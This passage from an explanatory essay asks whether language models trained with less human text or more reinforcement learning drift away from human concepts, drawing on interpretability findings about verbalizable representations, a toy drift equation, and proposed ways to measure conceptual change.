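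The model had already gone through ordinary pretraining, however, so it knew Python and had read a great deal of human mathematics. It also chose its problems within three types that the researchers had defined. The experiment shows that a pretrained model can improve without new human tasks, but not that it would develop its own concepts.

A study of Anthropic's Claude models looked at concepts directly. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues looked for the parts of a model's internal state that it could put into words. They measured how a small change in a layer's activations h would affect the words the model might write then or later, and averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts. The average effect J gives a score for every token in the vocabulary:

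lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the model's final internal state, W turns the result into token scores, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are those the model is disposed to say, even if it isn't about to say them. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" scored highly just before the model answered "Soccer". Replacing the internal direction for soccer with the one for rugby made it answer "Rugby".

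These word-linked directions never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in the model's internal state. The researchers then split the model's representation of a concept into the part that these directions could express and the remainder. The word-linked part held about 6 to 7 percent of the variance. Replacing it with another concept's word-linked part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with only 5 percent when they swapped the remainder.

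Much of the remaining variance, which is more than 90 percent of the total, involves familiar matters. Variance also doesn't measure the number of concepts, so the figure doesn't show that more than 90 percent of the model's concepts are foreign to people. For example, when Claude had to continue a passage in the past tense, it used the right tense although the word "past" never appeared among the high-scoring words. The word did appear when the researchers asked when the events had happened. The model had evidently represented an ordinary grammatical concept in both cases, but in a form it could readily name only in the second.

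When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the word-linked part, Claude could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. They also trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, and its behavior improved even when nobody interrupted it. A model that has to explain itself in human language may therefore also reason more with concepts that have human names, which would preserve some of the pull toward human concepts during RL.

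The researchers compared a base model with its post-trained version and found that the word-linked part had come to reflect the assistant's point of view. Reactions such as concern about safety appeared while the model was still processing the user's message. These are recognizable human concepts, but the method could hardly have detected any other kind, because each of its directions corresponds to a token. If post-training had created a useful concept without a name, it would most likely have been in the remainder.

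### A toy model of drift

A simple calculation illustrates how the human-text share could matter over many generations. It is an illustration, not an estimate for any real model. Each model trains on a share h of human text and otherwise on its predecessor's output. That output adds a further drift d to whatever distance Dₜ the predecessor had already moved from human concepts. If a model trained on a mixture ends up at the weighted average of its sources, then

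Dₜ₊₁ = (1 − h)(Dₜ + d)

The distance stops growing when Dₜ₊₁ equals Dₜ, which gives

D = d(1 − h) / h

Starting from a model with no drift, the distances in multiples of d are:

| Human share | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 20 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 9 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 4.9 | 18 | 99 |
| 0% | 1 | 5 | 20 | No limit |

When h is small, the eventual distance depends heavily on h, but the drift takes many generations to reach it. After five generations, a 1 percent human share gives only about a third more drift than a 10 percent share. We could therefore learn little about the long run from a single model trained with little human text. At 55 percent, roughly the human share of the *K2-Horizon* corpus on the looser count, the eventual distance would be only 0.8d.

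The most important assumption is that drift adds up linearly, with every generation moving in the same direction. If each moved in a random direction instead, the typical distance would settle at

d(1 − h) / √(h(2 − h))

The distance is then 2.1d with a 10 percent share of human text and 7d with a 1 percent share, compared with 9d and 99d in the linear version. With no human text, it would still grow without limit, but only as the square root of the number of generations. Random errors would behave more like this, while a bias that all the models share, such as a common rewriting habit, would behave more like the linear version.

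The calculation also assumes that d is constant, that a token of human text has as much influence as a token of machine text, and that human writing doesn't change. If people start to write and think more like the models they use, human text will no longer be a fixed reference point. RL doesn't appear in the equation, but it could increase d by changing how each model reasons before it writes training text for the next. Tripling d with human text at a 50 percent share would give an eventual distance of three times the original d, less than the nine times that would result from cutting the share to 10 percent.

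The equation also doesn't distinguish between kinds of drift. The cruder human concepts left by model collapse and any better concepts produced by RL on outcomes would both count as distance from human text.

### Conditions for weakening

These arguments don't give a date or a particular human-text share at which the pull would weaken. They do suggest four conditions that would make it more likely:

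| Condition | Does it hold in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| RL starts from random parameters | Not for the leading language models; at least one new company plans it |
| Models pass through many generations with little fresh human text | Not in the disclosed training data |
| Models reason without words | Partly |
| People don't design the scores | Only in limited experiments |

A model trained from random parameters would start without the concepts that pretraining provides. Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that intends to build superintelligence with RL. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, describes a plan with "no pre-training, no human data to shortcut the system" in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.

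Sutton also co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, consider synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator. If they are right, RL from random parameters will be hard to extend beyond games without a lot of real-world experience, which is slow to gather.

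The second condition depends on repetition as well as the share of human text. A wholly synthetic corpus such as Pleias' SYNTH doesn't meet it, because its text is only one step removed from Wikipedia articles and other documents. The other disclosed corpora contain large amounts of human writing, and developers can reuse their archives. Old text would keep new models close to the concepts of the people who wrote it, though it wouldn't help the models follow later changes in human concepts. The condition could come closer to being met without anyone noticing if laboratories stopped collecting new human text or failed to recognize machine text on the web.

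A model that reasoned without words would not need to express its intermediate steps in human language. Pachocki's report on OpenAI's models suggests that such reasoning is starting to matter, though leading models still write long chains of thought.

The last condition is harder to define, since people build every AI system for some purpose. It depends on how much of a human way of thinking the score contains. A score based on patients' survival contains much less than a rubric that lists the steps of a diagnosis, which contains a lot, even though people chose to value survival. DeepSeek's models already write some of their own tasks and checks, but within categories that people recognize, such as trip planning.

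Induction Labs, a small AI company, claims to have gone further by letting a model choose what to explore in a computer terminal. *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore*, a promotional IBTimes UK article that relies on the company's own account, reports the company's claim that the model reached up to five times as many different situations as a fixed strategy. The company then trained another model only on that experience, without human supervision in that stage, and says this second model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at simulating a terminal. However, people designed the terminal, so its files, commands and error messages already reflect human categories.

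Meeting all four of these conditions wouldn't guarantee that a model develops unfamiliar concepts. AlphaZero came close to meeting them, yet it developed many concepts that chess players know. For the pull toward human concepts to weaken, the subject must also be one where other concepts work at least as well.

### How to measure a change

A useful experiment would compare models that are about equally capable but were trained with different amounts of human text or RL. Otherwise, differences in their concepts might come from differences in ability, as Olah's argument implies. Developers could give copies of one base model different kinds of RL and compare versions that reach similar scores.

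One test would use human judgments of similarity. Researchers would show people three items and ask which is least like the other two, then find the model's choice from the distances between its activations. Random choices would match people's a third of the time. If the model agrees with people at a rate a, and people agree with each other at a rate c, a fair score would be

(a − 1/3) / (c − 1/3)

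Suppose people agree with each other 70 percent of the time, and a base model agrees with them 62 percent of the time before RL and 55 percent after. The score would fall from 0.78 to 0.59. If it kept falling with more RL, and fell more with outcome-based rewards than with rubrics, that would be good evidence that the pull toward human concepts was weakening. Researchers would need to check several layers, because a concept could move between layers without disappearing.

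Researchers can also compare models with brain recordings. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) starts from the idea that if models and brains both approximate the same reality, whatever makes models more alike should also make them more like brains. The paper considers factors such as size and competence, and researchers could add the share of human text in training and the amount of RL.

Less similarity to people could also mean that a model's concepts had become muddled. To find useful new concepts, researchers could analyze a language model's successful and failed attempts with the method Schut and colleagues used on AlphaZero. They would keep only the internal directions that were missing from the base model and affected performance when changed.

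As a third measure, researchers could take successive models, suppress the word-linked directions that Gurnee and colleagues found, and record how much performance on hard problems falls. If the drop were smaller in newer models, their reasoning would depend less on concepts they could readily put into words, even if their written explanations still read well.

Medicine would suit such tests because grouping patients by diagnosis can give different results from grouping them by outcome. Researchers could train one copy of a model to predict hospital notes, reward another for choosing treatments that led to recovery in a realistic simulator, and then compare which patients each copy represented as similar. If the second copy grouped patients by their response to treatment, and those groups did not match the diagnosis of sepsis, it would have moved away from the physicians' concept for a reason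 that physicians could test.
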